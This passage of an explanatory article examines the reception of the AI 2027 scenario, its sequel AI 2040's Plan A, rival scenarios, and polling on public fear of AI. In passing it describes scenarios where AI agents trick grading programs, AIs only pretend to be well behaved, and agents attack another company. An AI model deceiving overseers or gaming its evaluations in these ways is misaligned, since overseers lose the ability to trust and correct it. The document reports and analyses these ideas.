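which puts it between about June 2027 and January 2028. This is a rough calculation and not the team's forecast. Much of the scenario's progress in early 2027 comes from AI speeding up AI research, and a small shortfall in that speed-up could cause a much longer delay. The team had also changed its model to allow for the training an AI needs before it benefits from better software, which makes a very fast rise to superintelligence less likely.

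The August forecasts added the assumption that AI developers go as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Anyone who compares them directly with the medians from 2025 could repeat January's mistake, because a pause by the leading companies would make the real dates later without showing that the forecast was wrong.

At least eight outlets carried January's delay, counting the Washington Post and the Irish Examiner's reprint, while the April update, which brought the forecast forward by eighteen months, appears to have circulated mainly through the project's own blog. Part of the reason may be that a postponed doomsday is a familiar comic story, whereas people expect doomsayers to move the date closer. The April change was also harder to explain, because it concerned the automation of coding and the year in the title had not changed. Anyone who had followed the forecast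 only through January's headlines would have been surprised that September, when Kokotajlo appeared in the Senate and gave even odds that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028.

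## Scenarios written in reply or in imitation

Writers outside the AI Futures Project were also publishing scenarios that put dates on future events. A rival scenario might be a reply to AI 2027, since Kokotajlo and colleagues had encouraged readers to "debate and counter" it. It might also be unrelated, since intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic planners have long used scenarios. The longest of the later scenarios, AI 2040, came from Kokotajlo's team.

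### Delays, plateaus and a crash

*An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, which a writer called Yitzi published in 2025, describes a future in which outside shocks delay AI. Such delays would challenge AI 2027's dates but not its account of how AI would speed up its own development. The same intelligence explosion could still follow a financial crash that held AI back for five years. The year in the title suggests that the piece responds to AI 2027 but doesn't prove it.

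*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, combines outside shocks with technical limits. It is part of a project called Advanced AI: Possible Futures and has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one developer or several lead the field. In the Plateau scenario, companies run out of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and a trade war helps scare off investors. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as anyone has publicly used. In one ending, the gains are modest, AI stocks collapse and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, the attempt works, a rival releases a similar model, and hackers use a version with its safeguards removed.

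Another of the five, Take-off, is much closer to AI 2027. By September 2027, AI progress at FrontierAI has outpaced human understanding. A small team suspects the company's AIs of only pretending to be well behaved, and a whistleblower goes public. AI 2027 describes much the same sequence in the same autumn. The centre thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland, among more than a dozen other people, for their input or comments, so ideas may have passed between the two projects in either direction. But it presents its scenarios as material for policymakers to test their plans against, not as an answer to AI 2027.

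Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which James van Geelen and Alap Shah published in February 2026, describes an economic collapse. They called it a thought exercise and a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI agents replace travel booking sites, then financial advisers, tax preparers and routine legal work. Professionals lose well-paid jobs and take gig work, which pushes down wages for everyone. Mortgages come under strain and software companies default on their loans. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% from its peak.

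People viewed the report millions of times, and news stories attributed a fall in the share prices of large technology and financial firms to it. If they were right, the report changed investors' behavior within days, an effect no one has shown for AI 2027. But share prices fall for many reasons, and the South China Morning Post found that Chinese investors were unfazed by the report. A better test would compare the share prices of the companies most exposed in the scenario with those of similar companies it did not mention.

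The economics drew heavy criticism. The Economist's headline was that the note got its economics wrong, and a Financial Times headline called them "extreme and improbable". Van Geelen and Shah imagined output that keeps growing in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy, which they called "Ghost GDP". But somebody has to buy whatever the economy produces. Suppose output rises from 100 to 105 while workers' spending falls from 60 to 45. Everybody else, including the owners of AI companies, must then increase their purchases by half, from 40 to 60. Building data centres might account for some of that increase. If it doesn't account for enough, output falls too, rather than growing as Ghost GDP requires.

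Van Geelen and Shah are not known to have said that they were answering AI 2027. Like AI 2027, their scenario has a near year in its title and follows a chain of consequences to a disaster, but these similarities don't show that it was a reply.

### From forecasting to recommending

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, opens by stating that AI 2027 predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", and offers a "positive vision" of what should happen instead. This summary of AI 2027 is gloomier than the one on the original site. In 2025 the team described the slowdown ending as "a more hopeful way things could end", whereas *AI 2040* treats it as one of two outcomes to avoid.

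Larsen led the project, and the other listed authors are Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Alexander wrote some of the text, but less than he did for AI 2027. He explained in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, that leaving his name off also let him discuss the plan more freely.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wrote another scenario because AI 2027 had gone "mega viral" and they wanted to build on that success. The new scenario gives a more serious reason. The authors expect AI companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and think the industry has "no remotely adequate plan" for controlling it. They suspect that the heads of the leading companies know this but continue because each thinks he is a lesser evil than his rivals. The authors did not want to campaign for a lesser evil that could still end in extinction or a global dictatorship.

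Kokotajlo also had some informal evidence that companies would not slow down by themselves. Qubit's Hungarian article *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) retells a story he told on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. While speaking to about 100 people, some 40% of them staff at leading AI companies, he asked for a show of hands on how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which leaves one month for making the AI safe. A show of hands is weak evidence, but many of the people in the room worked for the companies in question.

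The team calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They recommend its policies without expecting governments to adopt them, but they do try to predict what the policies would lead to. Alexander explained that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. The justification of Kokotajlo's that he remembered most was that the plan should serve as a floor, so that when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask whether it would lead to an outcome as good as Plan A's.

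The title "AI 2040" refers to the year superintelligence arrives if governments hold it back. In the story, it would otherwise have come in 2030, which was Larsen's median, though Kokotajlo thought it would probably take less time. The title could again be misread, since anyone who sees only "AI 2027" and "AI 2040" might conclude that the team has postponed its forecast of superintelligence by 13 years.

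### What Plan A proposes

In the story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and by 2028 AI dominates the presidential election. The candidates debate five options:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to slow down, with checks on both sides |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects |
| C | Uses some of its lead to work on safety |
| D | Races at full speed (the default) |
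| S | Stops development indefinitely |

The winner chooses Plan A, and the two countries reach a deal in 2029. 80,000 Hours lists four principles behind it. Governments prohibit intelligence explosions driven by automated research. Developers publish how they train their AIs and what happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private. Companies in several countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since the deal began. The scenario's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. The methods include kill switches held by the rival and data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's territory to destroy its data centres.

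The deal has to work even if both sides try to cheat. Alexander explains that only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the rest. The team estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The chips would move to licensed sites where the other country's auditors could monitor their use. The monitoring technology doesn't fully exist yet. Alexander, who had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it, thought it would take a year or two.

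The remaining 1.5% is one reason the delay lasts only about a decade. The team calculated that a secret project with that many chips would need somewhat more than ten years to reach its own intelligence explosion. Chips and training methods also keep improving, and eventually a dangerous AI might need only a few scattered computers that no inspector could find. Agreements also break down over time. Alexander's examples were the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal.

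Life still changes quickly during the slowdown. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. Governments have by then paused AI at the level of the best human experts, and the plan allows the pause to continue if nobody has found a safe way to build smarter AI.

The authors do not think any of this is likely. Individual members of the team give Plan A a 3–15% chance, according to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. 80,000 Hours reports 5–20%, perhaps because it also counts plans that resemble it. Friedman adds that the team puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If that risk is the same every year, it comes to

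1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 6.3% a year

On Plan A's own figures, the deal has about a 51% chance of breaking down between 2029 and 2040, before superintelligence arrives. Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The plan is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

### Scenario scrutiny

The team calls its method scenario scrutiny. Someone with a policy proposal tries to write a detailed and plausible future in which it succeeds. If the story is hard to write, the policy is less likely to work than it seemed, or has side effects that its supporters had not noticed. The team thinks the practice is rare in AI policy because people don't want to find problems with their own proposals, and looking for problems in a rival's is a lot of work for little reward.

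The fourth principle of Plan A is a good example. Suppose somebody proposes only that the United States and China slow down, publish their research and let other countries catch up. Writing this as a scenario, rather than a slogan, means working out what happens if the deal collapses in, say, 2035. By then both countries have spent years building data centres, so they restart the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped, and the intelligence explosion goes even faster than the one they avoided. Kokotajlo described this problem to 80,000 Hours. The team's solution is to be able to destroy the new data centres.

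In August, after publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret a scenario in which almost nothing important happens until there is a deal with China. He now thought the United States should regulate its own companies first, because there was already public demand for it and because China would be more likely to join a system that was working. When he appeared in the Senate that September, he made recommendations only for the United States.

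Friedman objected that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political transformation that the policy needs. The team's own standard supports him. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader argued that President Trump's tariffs showed how little incentives explain. A member of the team replied that needing a major power to act against its incentives still counts against a plan, but accepted that a plan could rely on irrational behaviour if somebody argued that the behaviour was likely. Plan A assumes a wise American president without arguing that one is likely. Scenario scrutiny can therefore show what would follow from the deal, and whether China would have reasons to keep it, but not whether Washington would offer it.

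Tóth Csaba, who praised the scenario in a comment on its launch post, pointed to another gap when he asked why the American government would leave superintelligence in private hands. He argued that the government has the legal power to take over the AI companies, and that candidates competing to sound toughest on an unpopular industry would have a motive to use it. He added that a government that believed in the danger would want control of the technology, while one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China.

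### How people received Plan A

Axios was the first to report on Plan A, focusing on the delay and the difficulty of getting the plan through a gridlocked Congress. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The Washington Post interviewed Kokotajlo about transparency, and tportal relayed the interview in Croatian. Kokotajlo said that companies should give the public access to advanced models they were using only for internal testing, and predicted that the companies wouldn't like this. He also expected that an American president would one day panic about AI, and hoped that ideas like Plan A would already be part of the public debate by then.

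Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* said the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. But its columnist also noted how much economic growth the plan contains and wondered whether promising prosperity might persuade people better than fear. Kokotajlo answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. He expected to annoy people through "clumsy framing" and hoped someone more savvy would turn the ideas into a more compelling plan.

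Zvi Mowshowitz collected the arguments on thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He listed the ten most common objections and found that a large share of his readers' comments fell outside them. He thought the team was "overly optimistic, but not crazy" about the scenario's very fast economic growth, and that the plan would survive much slower growth. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argued that the terms were too loose to count as an agreement. The team replied that it had debated how much structure to impose. It said that even a loose deal, with open research and the threat of destroying data centres, would improve on the present situation, and that it would gladly adopt a better design if someone had one.

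The team was less patient with Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who has worked at Google DeepMind. He thought the plan fixed too much in advance and left little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accused him of seriously mischaracterising the proposal and said the exact opposite was true. It named Tom Davidson, Richard Ngo and the blogger 1a3orn as constructive critics.

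Soon after publication, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate it internationally. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. He said both companies had until recently been following something like Plan D. He welcomed the petition as good news for Plan A but did not claim that Plan A had caused it.

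AI 2040 has probably reached far fewer people than AI 2027, though the figures are not directly comparable. AI 2027 had almost a million visitors within weeks, and the team does not appear to have published a total for the sequel. The launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, has 200 likes, 53 comments and 41 restacks (shares on Substack). These numbers reflect the enthusiasm of the blog's regular readers and are a poor guide to how many people opened the scenario's own website. The press coverage was international. In addition to the Croatian and Hungarian articles, the Japanese company Timewell published a guide that gave the length as 90 pages and remarked that the subtitle was not a very confident slogan.

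The sequel may have had a smaller audience because it was longer, Alexander wrote less of it, and its plan for inspecting data centres was less suspenseful than the close vote on the future of humanity in AI 2027. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said he would assign the sequel to his law students at the University of Texas and have them apply scenario scrutiny to their own policy ideas. AI 2027 is not known to have been used in this way.

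### What researchers do with the scenario

AI 2027 did not go through journal peer review. A reader of the project's blog recalled that the economist Tyler Cowen thought it should have been submitted to a journal, while Mowshowitz answered that the public argument about it was the peer review.

Researchers at RAND reviewed the field of AGI forecasting in early 2026 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). They thank Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, the co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, for their comments. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They advise officials to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the researchers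 want agencies to plan for early AGI in the same way.

On this view, the year in AI 2027's title matters less than the dispute over it suggested. An official who used the scenario to ask what her agency would do if an AI model were stolen has lost nothing if the theft happens in 2030 instead of 2027, but one who spent her whole budget on the assumption that it would happen in 2027 has made the mistake the review warns against. Sarma and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

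The review identifies a problem with most forecasts. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether anything she does would change it. The review calls for forecasts that depend on a choice, such as how AI would develop under one policy and under another. AI 2027's two endings do this in a simple form, since they differ because of one vote. But the story doesn't estimate how much a vote to slow down would reduce the chance of disaster, which an official would need to know to judge whether slowing down is worthwhile.

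*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's work more directly, but in a very limited role. The benchmark tests how well language models predict the effects of a policy, such as the American controls on chip exports in 2022. A model must predict whether the policy will be adopted, which groups it will affect and whether it will help or harm them. The researchers built a profile of each group from dated public records, and people annotated 679 cases for the main tests. They also gave the models background from two of the AI Futures Project's 2025 publications, but they gave this material little weight, evaluated it separately and never used it as the correct answer. If a benchmark treated a scenario as the truth, a model that had memorised it would score well even on events that never happened.

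## What happened to public and expert expectations

Polls from before and after AI 2027 came out in April 2025 differ on some questions, especially about jobs, and by the autumn of 2026 large majorities of Americans told pollsters that AI worried them. But several of the increases began before the scenario came out, and on the longest-running general question, Americans were no more worried in mid-2026 than in 2023. Among forecasters, a widely quoted public estimate moved away from 2027.

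Polls can show a change in expectations only if they repeat a question in the same words, and Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI cover a single moment. It tracks two series of YouGov polls. In one, workers say how worried they are about the automation of their jobs, and in the other, Americans say whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Neither question asks for a date. Someone whose forecast moved from 2060 to 2030 because of AI 2027 would answer yes to the robot question before and after, so the series would miss the kind of change the scenario was most likely to cause.

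### A steady average

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, published the results up to June 2026. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
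|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

The large national rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and the figure has hardly moved since. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. If the earlier surveys were about as precise, the margin for the difference between two of them is

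√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points

so the rise from 50% to 52% after AI 2027 could easily be chance.

Although the average held steady, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64 between 2024 and 2026. Young adults' concern rose 8 points between August 2024 and June 2025, mostly before AI 2027 was published, and another 8 points between Pew's two latest surveys. The 80,000 Hours video came out in July 2025, so its timing seems to fit only the second rise.

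McClain and Park's other results suggest more ordinary reasons. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Young adults also largely thought AI would make creativity and human connection rarer. Most used chatbots, and they were as likely to say the tools hurt their own creativity as helped it.

Pew's question is also a crude measure of fear of superintelligence, because people who expect AI to kill everyone in 2030 and people who are tired of AI-written emails can both say they are more concerned than excited.

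### The end of the human race

YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race, a question much closer to the scenario's subject. It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published the results for March and June 2025.

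| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The 6-point rise in concern between March and June 2025 is the change in these polls most likely to be an effect of AI 2027, which came out between the two dates. But the rise is only just bigger than chance would explain. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll, and if March's was similar, the margin for the difference is about 5.7 points. The rise also only returned concern to its level in November 2023, before the scenario was published.

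The number of people involved is another difficulty. The United States has about 265 million adults, so 6 points is roughly 16 million people. By the end of June, the website had probably received a few million visitors at most, from all over the world, and the 80,000 Hours video had not yet come out. Newspapers and podcasts reached more people than the website, but to account for the change they would have had to make most of those 16 million people newly afraid of extinction within three months.

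Answers to YouGov's other questions changed by similar amounts. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who were very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. The share rose from 58% to 63% for misleading deepfakes, from 44% to 49% for lost creativity, and from 41% to 46% for less face-to-face contact. AI 2027 says little about most of these subjects. Since these unrelated worries each rose 5 points, the 6-point rise in fear of extinction looks like part of a general souring on AI, or the result of a slightly more pessimistic sample in June.

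Americans had also started to become more pessimistic about AI before AI 2027 appeared. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, then to 41% in April and 47% in June, so nearly half of the increase came before the scenario was published.

Fear of extinction from AI rose while worry about jobs fell in one survey, which fits an effect of the scenario slightly better than it fits general gloom about AI. The share of employed Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. But the two changes cover different periods, and other polls soon showed job worries rising again. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

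### Alarming numbers in 2026

The 2026 polls look like much stronger evidence of a change in public mood, and several concern extinction directly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered another poll in September. Within weeks, Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll.

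| Poll | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Express Tribune's report, September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

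The shares range from 27% to 73%. Much of the difference must come from the wording, since the highest and third-highest come from polls published within weeks of each other. People can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely, so comparing YouGov's 43% from June 2025 with Quinnipiac's 73% would exaggerate any change. In 2026, YouGov asked a slightly different question, and 41% of Americans said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That result can't be compared with YouGov's earlier ones on AI because respondents might have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

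Headlines about a "first" can mislead in the same way. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reported on the 2026 edition of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. Fear of AI harming politics ranked third, at 51.9%, and fear of it harming the economy also made the top ten. The researchers had not asked about AI before, so these fears could not have appeared on an earlier list.

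Survey questions asked repeatedly show some increase in concern after 2025. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes this as a loss of momentum after attitudes had been improving. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. Much of the measurable change is in worry about work, although AI 2027 became famous for its ending.

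### The most important problem

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and AI 2027 forecast that 4% would name AI in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained the forecast by noting that the poll is hard to move and arguing that AI's most frightening abilities would stay secret.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* had no separate category for AI between April and September 2026. The nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, stayed at 1% or less, though Gallup may count some answers about AI elsewhere. By September the attack on Hugging Face had been public for two months, so secrecy could not explain the low figure. The other reason given in *AI 2027* has held up better so far.

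The 2027 forecast cannot be settled before 2027. But if AI 2027 predicted that real AI hackers would move the figure only to 4%, a flat result in 2026 does not show that the scenario failed to frighten people.

Jain's poll shows how weakly fear and political priority are connected. Besides the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name it. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both. Among those who thought extinction likely, the share naming AI was therefore

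2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

and among everybody else it was 4 ÷ 73, or about 5%. Rounding makes both figures approximate, but they are close. A scenario could persuade millions of voters that AI might kill them and still leave the list of issues they vote on almost unchanged.

### How far one video could move a poll

The 80,000 Hours video has had more than 10 million views. Suppose, generously, that each view came from a different American adult, that none of them was worried about AI beforehand, and that the video changed all of their minds. The national figure would rise by

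10 million ÷ 265 million ≈ 3.8 points

In Pew's June 2025 survey, half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI. If the viewers resembled the country, only the other half could have moved into that group, so the largest possible rise is 1.9 points, not 3.8. Pew's margin of error for a difference between two surveys is about 2.5 points, so it would probably detect a change of 3.8 points but could not reliably tell one of 1.9 from chance.

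The real effect must be much smaller, because many viewers live outside the United States, some people watched more than once, and the average view covered 29% of the video. About 363,000 people had clicked "like" by December 2025. If they were all American adults whose minds the video had changed, Pew's figure would have moved by 0.14 percentage points. This is a rough guide to scale, and the true shift could be larger because many people change their minds without clicking anything.

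A video could have a larger effect within one age group. The 8-point rise that Pew measured after June 2025 among the roughly 53 million Americans aged 18 to 29 equals about 4.2 million people. The video could have caused all of it only if 42% of its views came from different young Americans who were not already worried and who all changed their minds. It could account for at most a small part of the rise.

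These limits cover only the direct viewers of one video. Some of them told friends, and many other people read or watched something else about AI 2027. Lightcone estimated that 100 million people worldwide had come across the scenario in some form. If they were all American adults, the limit would be a change of 38 points, which is far too loose to rule out anything. The polls therefore rule out a large effect from the 80,000 Hours video, but not a modest one from all the coverage together.

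### What an experiment could find

An experiment would measure persuasion far better than a national poll. Suppose researchers recruited 2,000 people, randomly chose half to watch the AI 2027 video, showed the others a video of the same length about something else, and then asked everyone YouGov's question about the human race. If about 40% of people are normally concerned, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is

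1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.3 points

If the video made 10 in every 100 viewers newly concerned, the researchers would very probably detect it. The same effect among 10 million American viewers would add only 0.4 points in a national poll, which is too little to detect.

The researchers would still have to account for most YouTube viewers leaving a video early, since paid participants watch the whole thing. They could let participants stop watching when they liked, and repeat the question a month later to see whether the concern lasted. They could also ask when participants expect AGI, since a viewer might be no more frightened after the video but expect AGI ten years sooner.

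80,000 Hours' review of the video reported no measure of viewers' beliefs before and after watching. Its evidence of persuasion was comments and recommendations. Two people in the chat workspace of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, said they would choose the video if a friend were to read or watch only one thing about the importance or risks of AI. They probably know a good deal about explaining AI risk, but they were predicting the video's effect on other people, and they very likely cared about the subject already.

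### Forecasters moved the other way

Hobbyist and professional forecasters were more likely than the general public to have read AI 2027 closely. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general AI" will arrive, which requires passing several specified tests. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median answer moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028.

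Forecasters had been expecting to wait about 20 months, and almost a year later they expected to wait about 25. If the scenario had gradually persuaded them of 2027, the wait would probably have shortened. AI 2027 might still have had a brief effect in April 2025, but detecting it would require comparing the median forecast just before publication with the median a few weeks after.

The authors also pushed their dates back during 2025, so forecasters who followed them could have moved earlier or later. Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed most of that change in April 2026, yet in July the Metaculus median was still much later than it had been in August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because weakly general AI is an easier milestone than AGI as the team defines it. Metaculus users also come and go, so the median can change even if no individual changes their mind.

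The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. It asks the same people each time, so changes in the results don't come from a change in who is surveyed. Experts who changed their predicted dates between two surveys may have been influenced by AI 2027, but they had also seen a year's worth of new AI models, so the researchers would have to ask what changed their minds.

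AI Impacts, a group that asks AI researchers about the future of their field, published a survey in September 2026, 17 months after AI 2027 came out. But the researchers answered it in December 2024, when the scenario was still a draft, so it cannot show any effect of AI 2027 on their expectations. The survey could become a good baseline if AI Impacts asks the same questions again.

### Other reasons to change one's mind

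Several other developments could have changed opinions about AI, and most of them reached more people than AI 2027 did. One was the release of new AI systems. The biggest jump in Pew's series came as ChatGPT spread, two years before the scenario. By 2026 many Americans had used a chatbot at work or at school, and they could wonder how it might affect their jobs without having heard of AI 2027.

By the autumn of 2026, company leaders were also making the scenario's argument to much larger audiences, including people who may never have heard of AI 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a survey by AP-NORC, the polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The article presented this finding alongside company leaders' calls for a slowdown.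 The Express Tribune likewise linked its extinction poll to warnings from people in the industry.

The incidents of that summer were a concrete example of what those warnings described. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. The scenario includes hacking, but by then OpenAI's agents had actually attacked another company.

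Politics seems to have affected the answers as well. Among Democrats, 40% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", explains this gap better than AI 2027 does, since Vance read the scenario and Glenn Beck put its lead author on his show.

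Films may shape public expectations of AI more than any report does. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told poll interviewers that his main fear was self-driving trucks taking his job. When he turned to AI escaping human control, he mentioned *The Terminator*.

People who follow AI policy had another source for the 2027 date. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He also predicted that AI would automate AI research, warned that Chinese spies could steal the companies' secrets and expected the American government to become deeply involved. AI 2027, published ten months later, contains all of these ideas. Because Aschenbrenner's essays reached some of the same readers first with many of the same claims, it is particularly hard to separate their effect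 on expectations from that of AI 2027.

### Do vivid futures narrow the choices?

A scenario can change which policies people think are worth discussing without changing their forecasts. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that powerful stories about AI have this effect. They use the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of the future that a group shares and institutions help to sustain.

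They compared a statement on the danger from superintelligence by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible; and a text from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harms AI is already causing. For each, they asked what future it described, who would win and lose, what role science played and how much people could still change.

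The three disagree about almost everything, but Oldenburg and Papyshev found the same structure in all of them. Each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy, whether that is a global off-switch, free markets or resistance from below. Officials who accept one of these stories may stop considering policies that don't appear in it. The two scholars see traces of this in existing rules, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models needed attention, which treats danger as growing with computing power. They would rather see regulators watch what AI systems do and adjust the rules as they learn.

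The single decisive vote in AI 2027 fits the pattern well, though the scenario was not one of their texts. Someone who remembers only the plot might conclude that the choice is between racing and slowing down, and lose interest in liability law or in how chatbots affect schools. Saffron Huang similarly complained that the story gave her nothing to do.

AI 2027 can be partly defended because it invited rival scenarios and its sequel, AI 2040, set out five plans. But few people wrote a rival scenario, and the sequel probably had a much smaller audience.

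The argument is weakest where it moves from what a text says to what a government does. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and leave that question to future interviews. Analysing a document can show which options it leaves out, but not that an official stopped considering them. The American order they cite predates AI 2027, so it can illustrate the general pattern but not an effect of this scenario.

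Events in 2026 have given the argument little support so far. The senators and witnesses at the September hearing considered quite different remedies, from liability to limits on research computing. The public did not seem to have replaced one worry with another either. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also considered it highly important to limit environmental harm.

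Poll respondents can call every issue important, however, while a congressional office has to choose among issues because it has only a few staff and a limited number of hearings. If a vivid scenario does crowd out other policies, it is more likely to do so in Congress. The people who draft AI bills could say which proposals they dropped, when, and what they were reading at the time.
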